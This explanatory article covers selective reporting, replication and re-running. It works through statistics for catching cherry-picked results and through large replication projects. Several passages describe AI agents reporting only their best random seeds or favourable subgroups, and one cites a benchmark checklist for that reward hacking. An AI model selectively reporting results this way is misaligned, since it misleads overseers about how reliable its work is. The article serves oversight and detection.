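# Independent replication and re-running as a check on reported results

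## Selective reporting and the kinds of re-run

Replication means repeating a piece of research to see whether its result holds. Scientists use it to catch mistakes, fraud and flukes. It also guards against selective reporting, in which researchers run many experiments, or analyse one set of data in many ways, and report only what came out well. Such a report can mislead even when every result in it is true.

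The sender is the person, laboratory or AI system that runs the work and reports on it. The receiver is whoever must act on the report, such as a journal editor, a doctor choosing a drug, or an engineer deciding whether to release a piece of software. When the sender is an AI system, "overseer" is a more natural word for the receiver. The sender runs trials, each of which can be a whole experiment or a single analysis of existing data. It may not lie about any of them, but it decides which ones to show. The trials it doesn't show are called hidden trials.

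The assumption that the sender doesn't lie fits much of the problem, though it may look generous. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) note in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, an economic model of this situation, that outright falsification is rarer than hiding or delaying results and usually brings harsher penalties.

### A true report that misleads

Suppose a laboratory gives a food supplement to one group of people and a dummy pill to another, then compares their blood pressure. The effect size is how big the difference is, say four points. Some difference will turn up even if the supplement does nothing, because no two groups of people are alike. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the supplement had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the supplement is useless. Many fields call a result "statistically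 significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

When no effect exists, a sound test at the 0.05 threshold still gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when an effect of a given size does exist, and researchers often aim for 80%. Tests with low power are more likely to miss real effects. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) cites a review of 23 trials of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. On their own, 22 of the trials were not significant, but together the trials showed a 16% reduction in the odds of death.

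Suppose a sender tests 20 effects, none of which exists. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The sender therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. It writes up that result with its true p-value, sample and method, and leaves out the other 19. Every sentence in the report is accurate, but a receiver who thinks this was the only test will believe that such a fluke had a 5% chance of happening, when the chance was 64%. With 60 tests, the chance would be over 95%.

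The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Twenty analyses of the same data overlap, so they produce at least one false positive less than 64% of the time, but still more often than a single test would.

A well-known case shows how easily subgroup analysis can produce spurious findings. After a large international trial of aspirin for heart attack patients, the journal asked the researchers to check which subgroups benefited more or less. Richard Peto, one of the researchers, at first refused because he feared this would turn up spurious associations. He eventually agreed, but he also divided the patients by astrological sign, as the National Academies' committee recounts. In that analysis, aspirin had no benefit for Geminis and Libras and the most benefit for Capricorns.

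People disagree about exactly what goes wrong when the 19 null results go unreported. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) takes the example of 20 tests of whether jelly beans cause acne, one of them significant, and distinguishes the statistical result from the broader claim a researcher bases on it. On this account, the damage depends on how the null results relate to the broader claim. If they count as evidence that jelly beans do not cause acne, leaving them out hides 19 pieces of evidence against the claim and shows only the one in its favour. This seems right, and it explains why a correct p-value is not enough, because the receiver almost always wants to act on the broader claim.

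Selective reporting can also be unintentional. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies AI programs that write and run their own analysis code. It describes a hypothetical researcher who asks such an agent how a minimum wage increase affects employment. The agent looks at teenagers and at adults, sees a larger response among teenagers, and reports on teenagers. It accurately describes the analysis its code ran. The p-value would be valid if the researcher had chosen teenagers in advance, but it isn't valid here because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it.

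### Why scepticism is not enough

A receiver who knows all this can discount what it reads, but how far it should discount depends on a number it usually does not have. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* shows this with a simple model. A claim is either true or false. Each test comes out favourable with one probability if the claim is false (the false-positive rate) and a higher probability if it is true (the power). The researcher runs some number of independent tests and submits favourable ones to an editor, who asks for a fixed number of them.

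Put in a false-positive rate of 5%, power of 80%, and an editor who starts out thinking the claim as likely true as false. One favourable result from a single test should raise the editor's belief to 94%. If the researcher has been searching, the same submission is worth less:

| Tests the researcher ran | Chance of one favourable result or more if the claim is false | Correct belief when the editor asks for one | Chance of three or more if the claim is false | Correct belief when the editor asks for three |
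|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 87% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% | 8% | 93% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 88% | 53% |

A requirement of three favourable results is hard to meet with 20 tests but very easy to meet with 100. Sekeres proves that, whatever fixed number of favourable results an editor requires, the editor's correct belief approaches what it was before seeing the results as the number of tests grows. The standard therefore has to rise with the number of tests, which the report leaves out.

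Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes an optimistic economic argument that sellers will not conceal what they know. In the example, a seller of boxes of apples may be vague but may not lie. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". If the seller announces "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have announced seven. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's statement or silence allows, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

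*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has a known number of pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. It also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, but the buyer is not misled, because the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece shown. In the example of the 20 tests, a receiver who knows that there were 20 and sees one would assume that the other 19 failed, so the sender would gain nothing by hiding them.

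The argument depends on the receiver knowing how much there was to disclose, as Milgrom acknowledges. His buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions the case where nobody can check the number of data points but does not explore it.

In that case, a silent sender may be hiding something bad or may have nothing more to show. Later economists, starting with Dye in 1985, studied this problem, and Dai and colleagues bring it close to the research setting. In their model, the sender runs one public experiment, may then run more in private, and chooses which private results to disclose. The receiver does not know how many extra experiments the sender was able to run.

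In one of their examples, the state of the world is good or bad. The receiver takes action 0 if it thinks the chance of good is below one third, action 3 if above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the highest action possible. Suppose the public experiment leaves the chance of good at 50%, and the receiver thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender could run one more, decisive experiment. A sender who runs it discloses good news and gets action 3, but says nothing about bad news. If the receiver hears nothing, it should lower its estimate from 50% to 37.5%, because silence is more likely in the bad state. But 37.5% still leads to action 2. A sender who hid bad news therefore gets action 2 instead of the action 0 that disclosure would have brought, even though the receiver reasoned correctly.

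Suspicion also harms honest senders. The receiver's estimate drops to 37.5% even when the sender had no further experiment to run, and the sender cannot prove that there was none. Dai and colleagues show that when the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender could run, and the sender could gain by showing more, the sender cannot get the result that a binding promise of full disclosure would have brought. If the receiver knows the maximum number, the sender can solve the problem by using up the whole allowance on uninformative experiments and showing every outcome, which proves that nothing is missing.

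In practice, it is hard to know how many trials or analyses were run. Drug companies register some trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, but they can run others after a drug's approval. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials whose results were due to the FDA between 2018 and 2019, of which about 41% met the one-year deadline. Records are worse for analyses of existing data because human researchers rarely write down every analysis they fit and discard, as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, helps with the planned tests but cannot expose null results from unplanned exploratory work.

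### Four ways to run the work again

If the receiver cannot learn how many trials there were, it can still re-run the work, or have someone else do so, to get evidence that the sender did not cherry-pick the result. People use "re-running" for four activities, which differ in how much of the original work stays fixed.

Re-execution means running the same code on the same data again. It changes who runs the code and on what machine, but keeps everything else the same, including the sender's choices.

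Reanalysis holds the data fixed and changes the analysis. Each version of the analysis is a specification, a complete set of choices about which people to include, which outcome to measure, which other factors to adjust for, and which statistical test to apply. Someone reanalysing the minimum wage data might keep the teenagers but measure hours worked instead of jobs. A different answer means little unless the new choices are defensible.

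In a replication, researchers study the same question with new data, keeping the method as close as possible to the original. For example, a second laboratory recruits new patients and gives them the same drug. The equivalent in a computer experiment is to repeat the run with new random draws, for instance by training the same model again from a different random starting point.

Agent replay applies only when an AI agent chose the analysis, because a human analyst would remember the first result. The receiver resets the agent and lets it choose again on altered data, such as a random part of the original dataset. The model, prompt, tools and configuration stay fixed, but the agent's choice may change with the data. In the minimum wage example, Gunsilius and colleagues would ask whether the agent still chooses teenagers when the altered data show a smaller effect for them.

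The four also differ in their detection power, the probability that a check flags a report that the sender did in fact select.

### Reproducibility and replicability

The meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" vary between fields. The National Academies' committee found that what one group calls reproducibility, another calls replicability. It drew on a survey of usage by Barba (2018), who sorted fields into three camps. The first uses the two words interchangeably. The second uses "reproducibility" for regenerating a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for reaching the same finding with new data. The third reverses those two definitions.

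The committee's definitions are now the usual reference point in the United States. Reproducibility is "obtaining consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code", under the same conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. The original team can carry out a replication in its own laboratory if it collects new data.

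Until recently, computing used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, puts badges on papers whose results another team has confirmed. In 2020, on the advice of a standards body, it swapped its definitions of the two terms to match other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), but it did not change the badges it had already issued. A "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 computing paper therefore means that another team obtained the result using the original author's materials, which the National Academies would call reproducibility.

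Re-execution tests what the National Academies call reproducibility, and replication tests what they call replicability. Reanalysis fits neither definition because it keeps the old data but changes the methods. Agent replay also fits neither, because the altered data usually come from the original dataset and the agent is free to change the method.

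## What a re-run can reveal about hidden trials

Re-execution cannot reveal hidden trials. Suppose an AI agent trains the same model 20 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples. The agent then reports only the run with the highest accuracy. If the overseer runs the agent's code again with the same data and seed, the overseer will get the reported accuracy, which shows that the agent did not invent the number. But the accuracy would be the same if the agent had run only that seed, so the overseer learns nothing about the other 19 runs.

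A mismatch is not evidence of selection either, because a change in how the code runs can also cause one. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's fallback code ran a set of jobs one after another, which changed the random numbers each job received even though the seed was the same.

Reporting only the best seeds is a familiar trick, and evaluators look for it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents open scientific problems, has a checklist for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the work properly. The checklist includes whether the agent reported all the seeds of its new simulations or only the favourable ones.

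To learn about the hidden runs, the overseer needs a fresh draw, meaning a run with a new seed.

### Why a selected result falls back

Each run's accuracy is the model's true mean, its average over all possible seeds, plus the luck of its seed. The best of 20 runs almost always had good luck. A new run will on average land at the true mean, so the accuracy appears to drop. This is called regression to the mean. If the agent had run only one seed and reported it, a new run would be as likely to come out higher as lower.

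The size of the drop depends on how much the runs vary, which the standard deviation, s, measures. If accuracies follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds of runs fall within one s of the mean. The highest of n runs then exceeds the mean by s times

n × ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. Any of the n runs could be the highest, and a run at x is the highest if the other n−1 fall below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral. For n = 20 it comes to 1.87. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a shortcut that avoids the integral: the value below which a share 0.5264^(1/n) of normal draws fall. It gives 1.86.

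So if the true mean is 70% and s is one percentage point, the agent reports 71.9% on average.

The standard deviation between runs, s, varies widely in practice. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained an image-recognition model with 10,000 seeds and found a gap of nearly two percentage points between the best and the worst. If the scores were normally distributed, 10,000 of them would span about 7.7s, so s was about a quarter of a point and the best of 20 seeds would have scored about half a point above the average.

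Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 datasets to measure how much reporting the best of several seeds raises the AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In one experiment, the best of 10 seeds added 0.045 on average. In another, with random forests (which combine many randomly grown decision trees), the gain was 0.016 for 10 seeds and 0.026 for 100. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. It also shrank as the datasets grew, from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.005 at 10,000. Where s is close to zero, picking seeds gives the agent no real advantage for the overseer to detect.

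### What one check can detect

The overseer subtracts the re-run's accuracy from the reported accuracy and flags the report if this drop is too large. Suppose an honest report is one where the agent ran a single seed and reported the result. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the check flags an honest report, and suppose the overseer accepts a rate of 5%.

For an honest report, the reported and re-run numbers are ordinary draws from the same distribution, so the average drop is zero. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent numbers add up, so the drop has variance 2s² and standard deviation 1.414s. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so an honest report has a 5% chance of dropping by more than 1.645 × 1.414s = 2.33s, which is the threshold.

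If the agent reported the best of 20, the average drop is 1.87s. The best of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.53s, compared with s for a single run, because it nearly always lands in the upper tail. The variance of the drop is the sum of the two variances, 0.28s² + s² = 1.28s², so its standard deviation is 1.13s. The drop crosses the 2.33s threshold when it exceeds its average by 0.46s, or 0.41 standard deviations, which happens 34% of the time.

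The same steps give the detection power of larger checks:

| Check | Threshold | Average drop if selected | Standard deviation of the drop if selected | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh run | 2.33s | 1.87s | 1.13s | 34% |
| Mean of four fresh runs of the same claim | 1.84s | 1.87s | 0.73s | 52% |
| Unlimited fresh runs of the same claim | 1.64s | 1.87s | 0.53s | 66% |
| One fresh run of each of four claims, all selected, with the drops averaged | 1.16s | 1.87s | 0.56s | 89% |

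These figures are based on a normal approximation for the best of 20, whose distribution is actually slightly skewed. An exact calculation for the single claim gives 34%, 50% and 64%.

The 64% equals the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests. With unlimited re-runs, the overseer knows the true mean exactly and flags any report more than 1.64s above it. One honest run exceeds that threshold 5% of the time, which is also the false-positive rate of a single test, so the best of 20 runs exceeds it 64% of the time. Even unlimited re-runs of a single claim can't do better than this at a 5% false-alarm rate, because in the other 36% of cases the best of the agent's 20 seeds is a number that an honest agent could easily have got.

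Selective reporting is easier to catch when the agent has tried more seeds. If the agent reports the best of 100 seeds, one fresh run has a 57% chance of flagging it, and unlimited runs have a 99% chance. If it reports the best of five, the chances are 17% and 23%. These detection rates also determine how often an overseer has to re-run an agent's work to deter selective reporting.

The calculation assumes that the overseer knows s. An overseer who has to estimate s from the same four fresh runs should raise the threshold from 1.84 to 2.63 standard deviations, which reduces the power of the check. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, deal with this by measuring the seed noise of each problem separately. In their system, a language model tunes spacecraft controllers. The system then re-runs the best configuration on fresh seeds and reports the mean of the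 re-runs instead of the single best run. This way of reporting is worth copying even when a check flags nothing, because the mean of fresh runs is an unbiased estimate of the configuration's performance whether or not the agent reported the best of several runs.

The bell curve can also be a poor description of how results vary between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training AI agents to operate software, reports five runs of one training method that differed only in their seed. Their success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the normal formula would put the best of 20 runs at 1.18, which is impossible for a success rate. The researchers had earlier run one seed, seen it fail all 14 of its tests, and concluded that they had found a limit of the method, a claim they withdrew after the replication. Their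 first report was honest but based on an unlucky run, and a check that looks only for scores that drop on re-running would not have flagged it.

### Why to spread re-runs over claims

Four re-runs catch the agent 52% of the time if the overseer uses them all on one claim, and 89% of the time if the overseer uses one on each of four selected claims. This is because even an honestly reported number is partly due to chance. Re-running the same claim more times gives the overseer a better estimate of the true mean, but it doesn't reduce the chance variation in the one number the agent reported. Checking more reported numbers lets the overseer average out that variation.

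If the overseer re-runs k honest claims m times each, the average drop has variance s²(1 + 1/m)/k. Increasing k reduces the whole variance, while increasing m reduces only the 1/m term. Four runs of one claim give a variance of 1.25s², and one run of each of four claims gives 0.5s². One run of each of two claims gives s², the same as unlimited runs of a single claim, and has a detection power of 61%.

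If the claims have different standard deviations, the overseer should divide each drop by the standard deviation for that claim before averaging.

Repeating a run can be worthwhile when setting up a new one takes much more time or money. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a case where AI agents write several programs for the same idea and each program can run with several seeds. A new program averages out variation between programs and between seeds, while another seed for an old program averages out only the variation between seeds. They calculated that one seed per program was the best use of a budget unless writing a program used roughly 10 to 13 times as much of it as running a seed. An overseer who needs a week to set up each claim and a minute to repeat it therefore has a good reason to repeat it a few times.

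### When only some claims are selected

The 89% is for an agent that picked the best seed for all four results. If the agent ran most experiments once and picked the best seed only where the first result disappointed, the claims it ran once make the average drop smaller. The table compares one fresh run of each claim with four fresh runs of a single claim that the overseer picks at random.

| Selected claims among the four | One run of each claim | Four runs of one claim |
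|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 65% | 40% |
| 4 | 89% | 52% |

Spreading the runs across claims is clearly better when selection is a habit. When only one claim in four is selected, both checks are weak, and repeating is very slightly better. Judging each claim against its own stricter threshold helps little, raising the 15% only to 16%. An overseer with good grounds to suspect a particular claim could put all four runs on that claim and get 52%.

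A flag on the average shows only that the agent's reports, taken together, are too good. The overseer would need further runs to find out which claims were selected.

### What to draw again

A re-run can reveal hidden trials only if it repeats the random step whose results the agent selected from. In the study by Ning and colleagues, between 69% and 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds the researchers tried. If an agent had written five programs for an idea and reported the best, an overseer who re-ran that program with a new seed would usually have got the reported number back. The luck was in how the agent wrote the program, so the overseer would have needed a newly written program for the same idea.

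That study shows how far results fall at each stage. Agents wrote several programs for each of several ideas for improving a standard classification model. The researchers picked the idea with the best average score and then its best program. On the data used to choose them, the chosen programs beat the baseline by about 0.7 percentage points when the agents were tightly restricted and about 1.5 when they had more freedom. On a different portion of the data, the same programs beat it by 0.48 and 0.80 points, and fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of the difference between the chosen and fresh programs, and on the median task the gap was only 0.03 and 0.02 points. Selection also doesn't explain all of the fall between the two portions of data, because the amount of training data changed too.

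The final drop matters to someone who wants to know whether the idea is good, but someone who only wants to use the chosen program can ignore it, since the program still works.

If the trials differ in more than luck, the one selected may really be better. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the bias from scoring several models on shared data and taking the best. The bias builds up while the models perform about equally and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead. So if an agent tries 20 methods and one is much better than the rest, the result it reports for that method can hold up on a fresh run. The other 19 trials remain hidden, but they are less of a concern for the overseer.

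Judging methods by their best run also favours those whose scores vary more between runs, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) points out for AI systems that learn to play Atari games. If two methods both average 70%, with standard deviations of one and three points, the best of 20 runs averages 71.9% for the first and 75.6% for the second.

Small adjustments to a single analysis are much harder to catch than new seeds. If a sender nudges an otherwise honest estimate up by 0.2s, one fresh run flags it about 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. For senders who choose among analyses of the same data, the overseer could instead draw a specification at random. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, call independent redraws "fast" p-hacking and small tweaks, such as moving the cut-off for outliers, "slow" p-hacking. In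 their model of journals that prefer significant results, redrawing always makes published estimates more biased. Tweaking can make them less biased if the journals' preference is strong, because it lets through results from just below the threshold, which are less extreme than the ones that cleared it without tweaking.

The overseer must also hold everything else constant. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which language models improve themselves, used three seeds to test a method based on majority voting. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11 old ones. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. The first seed had originally run on a larger set of problems than the other two, which might have explained the change from a net gain to a net loss. *Phantom Gains* ruled this out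 by scoring all three seeds on the same 175 problems.

### Data the sender has not seen

Re-running an experiment with new seeds doesn't reveal a problem in the data. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes an agent that compared several versions of a classifier. The best version got 90 of 120 test items right, against 86 for the baseline, but the gain came from leakage of information from the test data into training. A re-run with a new seed would probably have produced the same gain.

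The usual remedy is held-out data. The receiver keeps back some observations and uses them to test whatever the sender reports. Since the sender could not search these observations, the luck that selected the finding does not carry over to them. The arithmetic is the same as in the seed example. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the largest estimate. A held-out sample as big as the researcher's has the same detection power as one fresh run, 34%. A sample four times as big is equivalent to four fresh runs and has 52%, while one a quarter of the size has only 19%. Keeping back more data makes the check stronger but leaves the honest researcher with less to work with.

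Held-out data also become a weaker check with repeated use. Each time a sender learns how a result did on them, it can adjust its next attempt, and after enough rounds it has searched the held-out data too. Roth describes a remedy that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, the "reusable holdout", which lets a sender query the data repeatedly while limiting how much each answer reveals. Roth's own proposal allows only one use.

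He also cites ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. When a team led by Benjamin Recht built a new test set by the original method, every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth attributes the drop to years of reuse, but Recht's team attributed it mainly to slightly harder pictures. Any check on new data can be hard to interpret for this reason, because the new data can differ from the old in ways unrelated to selection.

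### Noise as bait

Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, propose another way to use data that the sender has not seen. The owner of a dataset publishes a copy with random errors and keeps the clean version for testing. Some variables, called baits, will match the outcome in the published copy only because of the errors. Someone who searches the copy for any match is likely to report a bait, which will fail on the clean data.

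In their model, each of N people in a dataset either has some outcome, such as a disease, or does not. The dataset also has infinitely many yes-or-no variables, such as genetic markers, and one of them is the true cause and matches the outcome for everyone. The dataset's owner flips each entry of each variable with some small probability, the noise level, and leaves the outcome unchanged. A researcher then proposes a cause, which passes if it matches the outcome for all N people in the clean data.

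The researcher is one of two types. A "maven" knows enough to narrow the cause down to two candidates, the true one and a plausible rival that is actually the exact opposite of the outcome. A "hacker" knows nothing and searches every variable. Because there are infinitely many variables, the hacker can always find one that matches the outcome perfectly in the noisy copy. Proposing such a variable is provably the hacker's best strategy, even though the hacker knows about the baits.

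The match a hacker finds passes only if noise flipped none of its N entries, which has probability (1 − noise level)^N. With 100 people and 1% noise, this is 37%, so 63% of perfect matches are baits. The maven picks the better match of two candidates. This choice is wrong only if noise flips at least 100 of their 200 entries, which practically never happens. In the seed example's terms, the check has a detection power of 63% and a false-alarm rate of about zero.

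The owner gains 1 if the true cause passes, loses 1 if a wrong one passes, and gets 0 if the proposal fails. If a share h of researchers are hackers, the best noise level is

[h/(1−h) ÷ C(2N−1, N)]^(1/(N−1)),

where C(2N−1, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from 2N−1. It rises with the share of hackers and falls with the number of people in the data. If a fifth of researchers are hackers, the owner's average payoff is 0.6 without noise and 0.73 with 1% noise in a dataset of 100. The formula puts the best level at about 25%, which brings the payoff almost to 0.8, the most that is possible when a fifth of researchers have nothing to offer.

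Demanding stronger evidence would not have the same effect, because someone who searches long enough will meet any fixed standard, as happened with Sekeres's editor. Echenique and He show that the best policy combines the strictest possible test with the same amount of noise.

The 25% figure is not a practical recommendation, because the model makes the maven's task unrealistically easy by having the rival explanation be wrong about every person. Echenique and He also consider a rival that is unrelated to the outcome, so it matches about half the time by chance. Noise then misleads the maven more often, but with only 10 people in the data, a little noise is still worthwhile if more than 0.53% of researchers are hackers. They also simulate something closer to ordinary research, where the outcome depends on three of 20 variables plus chance, and there are 20 observations. The hacker runs all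 1,140 possible three-variable regressions and reports the best fit, while the maven compares two. Noise reduces the harm done by the hacker but also makes the maven choose the wrong explanation more often, and when 20% of researchers are hackers, some noise is still better than none.

In the model, a researcher without a hypothesis can never find the truth, because the true cause is one among infinitely many variables. Real researchers do sometimes discover things by exploring data, and noise would penalise them along with the hackers, a further drawback that the model omits. Honest researchers with the right hypothesis would also tend to underestimate the effect unless they corrected for the noise, since random errors in a variable weaken its measured relationship with the outcome.

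Adding noise has an advantage over holding back part of the data when the observations depend on each other. It is not obvious which days of a time series, or which members of a social network, an owner could hold back as an independent test. Adding noise avoids this choice because the owner can publish every observation.

But added noise becomes less effective with repeated use, as held-out data do. Echenique and He model an owner who must make the test data public, and so tests each month's proposals against the next month's noisy release. Hackers can combine past releases, and as these accumulate, the noise cancels out and reveals the original data. In this model, adding noise is worthwhile at first, but the owner eventually does best to publish the original data.

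## Large replication projects and what their results say about selection

The checks described so far test one claim or one sender. Since 2015, teams of researchers have also replicated published findings by the dozen or the hundred and counted how many held up. The resulting percentage is a poor measure of how much selective reporting goes on in a field, though many people read it that way. One common kind of selective reporting does not change the percentage, and several things other than selective reporting lower it.

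### The SCORE replications

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) programme to develop automated ways to judge how far to trust a research claim. Some teams re-ran original code, reanalysed original data or collected forecasts of which claims would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers.

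The researchers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 journals, balanced by journal and by year of publication (2009 to 2018), and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. The papers covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Each had to analyse quantitative data on people or on groups such as firms, and to claim a positive result, usually one with a p-value below 0.05.

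The sample was no longer random once researchers took on the papers that suited their skills, equipment and budgets. They started on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample and 35% of the finished papers. Most of the papers that dropped out did so because of time and cost, and expensive studies could plausibly replicate either better or worse than cheap ones.

Each team wrote a plan before running its replication, using the original materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including an author of the original study if one agreed, and the team then registered the approved plan. Teams were instructed to test the claim in good faith, which allowed them to change a method that no longer suited the time or place. They collected new data for 128 claims and, for the other 146, used existing data that the original researchers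 had not used.

The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original study had reported, and 86% of replications had at least 75% power. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were significant in the original direction, 24 were significant in the opposite direction, and 98 showed no significant effect. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the success rate is 49.3%. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from 13 papers, and chance could easily produce differences of this size between the six fields.

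Effects were also smaller in the replications. Among the results that the researchers could convert to correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The median effect fell by 82% when measured by the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one variable that goes along with variation in the other. Four out of five papers had a smaller effect when replicated.

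Because the effects shrank, the replications probably had less power than the 99.6% figure suggests. A test has that much power when the true effect is about 4.6 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate. If the true effect is only 40% as large as the original study reported, which is the ratio of the two medians, it is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the replication will be significant only about 45% of the time. Some of the effects that failed to replicate are therefore probably real, but smaller than the original studies reported.

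### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other definitions of a successful replication. The success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with significance in the original direction in the middle. Six of the thirteen are:

| A replication succeeds if | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| the original and new data, pooled, give a significant result in the original direction | 74.8% |
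| it does not rule out an effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| its estimate falls where chance error in both studies would put it 95% of the time | 51% |
| it is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| its estimate lies inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| the original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

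A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value. Under the last two definitions, a replication fails if it finds an effect either much larger or much smaller than the original study did. Both definitions also treat one of the two estimates as exact. Most of the replications had larger samples and so narrower intervals, which helps explain why the last definition is the hardest to meet.

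Pooling the original and replication data gives the highest replication rate because every original result was positive, so part of the pooled evidence favours the claim before the replication starts. If the sender selected the original result, any good luck in that result also counts in the pooled test. A receiver worried about selection should judge the claim on the new data alone.

### Earlier projects

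The Open Science Collaboration (2015) ran the first large project of this kind, in psychology. Colin Camerer and colleagues then replicated economics experiments (2016) and social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* (2018). *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) compares the three projects.

| Project | What the researchers replicated | Planned power | Significant in the original direction |
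|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 studies from three psychology journals, 2008 | 92% on average for the original effect | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | All 18 laboratory experiments that compared separate groups of people, in two leading economics journals, 2011 to 2014 | 92% on average for the original effect | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 social science experiments, 2010 to 2015 | 90% for three quarters of the original effect, then 90% for half of it | 57% after the first stage, 62% after the second |

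The projects chose and tested their claims differently. The psychology teams picked from 158 available articles, completed 100 replications, and by default tested the last result in each article. Camerer's economics team replicated every paper that qualified, so it could not choose easy targets, but it tested only the most important significant finding from each. In the social science project, if an experiment failed to replicate with the first sample, the team collected more data and tested it again.

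Psychology's overall replication rate of 36% also varied by branch. Fewer than 30% of results in social psychology replicated, compared with about half in cognitive psychology.

Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 prominent cancer papers. For positive effects, the median effect size was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Counting a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria, they replicated 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) and 12 of 15 null effects (80%). Earlier, researchers at the biotechnology firm Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer findings and succeeded with six.

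### Hidden null results do not lower the rate

In a 2016 survey by *Nature*, over 90% of researchers named selective reporting as a cause of irreproducible results, more than any other cause. The usual explanation is that journals reject statistically insignificant results, or researchers never write them up, so many published results are flukes that later fail to replicate.

Vu proves that leaving insignificant original results unpublished cannot lower the replication rate if nothing else changes. The rate is the share of significant original results whose replications are also significant and in the same direction, so it does not depend on how many insignificant results journals publish.

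Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, illustrates this with the example of a drug whose true effect is 2.5 standard errors. Many laboratories each test the drug once, and replicators aim for 90% power.

| What reaches print | Average published estimate | Average significant estimate | Average replication estimate | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 2.50 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 77% |
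| Only significant results | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 77% |
| Insignificant results five times as often as significant ones | 1.87 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 77% |

The average published estimate changes a lot from row to row, but the average significant estimate is always 2.99, because an estimate must exceed 1.96 to be significant and this excludes laboratories that happened to get low estimates. The replications average 2.50, the true effect. The estimates therefore shrink even in the first row, where no results were withheld, because the replicators selected only significant results. The SCORE researchers similarly chose only positive claims, and they note that this alone would make effects shrink somewhat.

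The theorem assumes that journals' preference for significant results doesn't change the pool of studies. Vu acknowledges that if researchers respond to this preference by searching for significance, the pool changes and the replication rate can fall.

### Power calculations lower the rate

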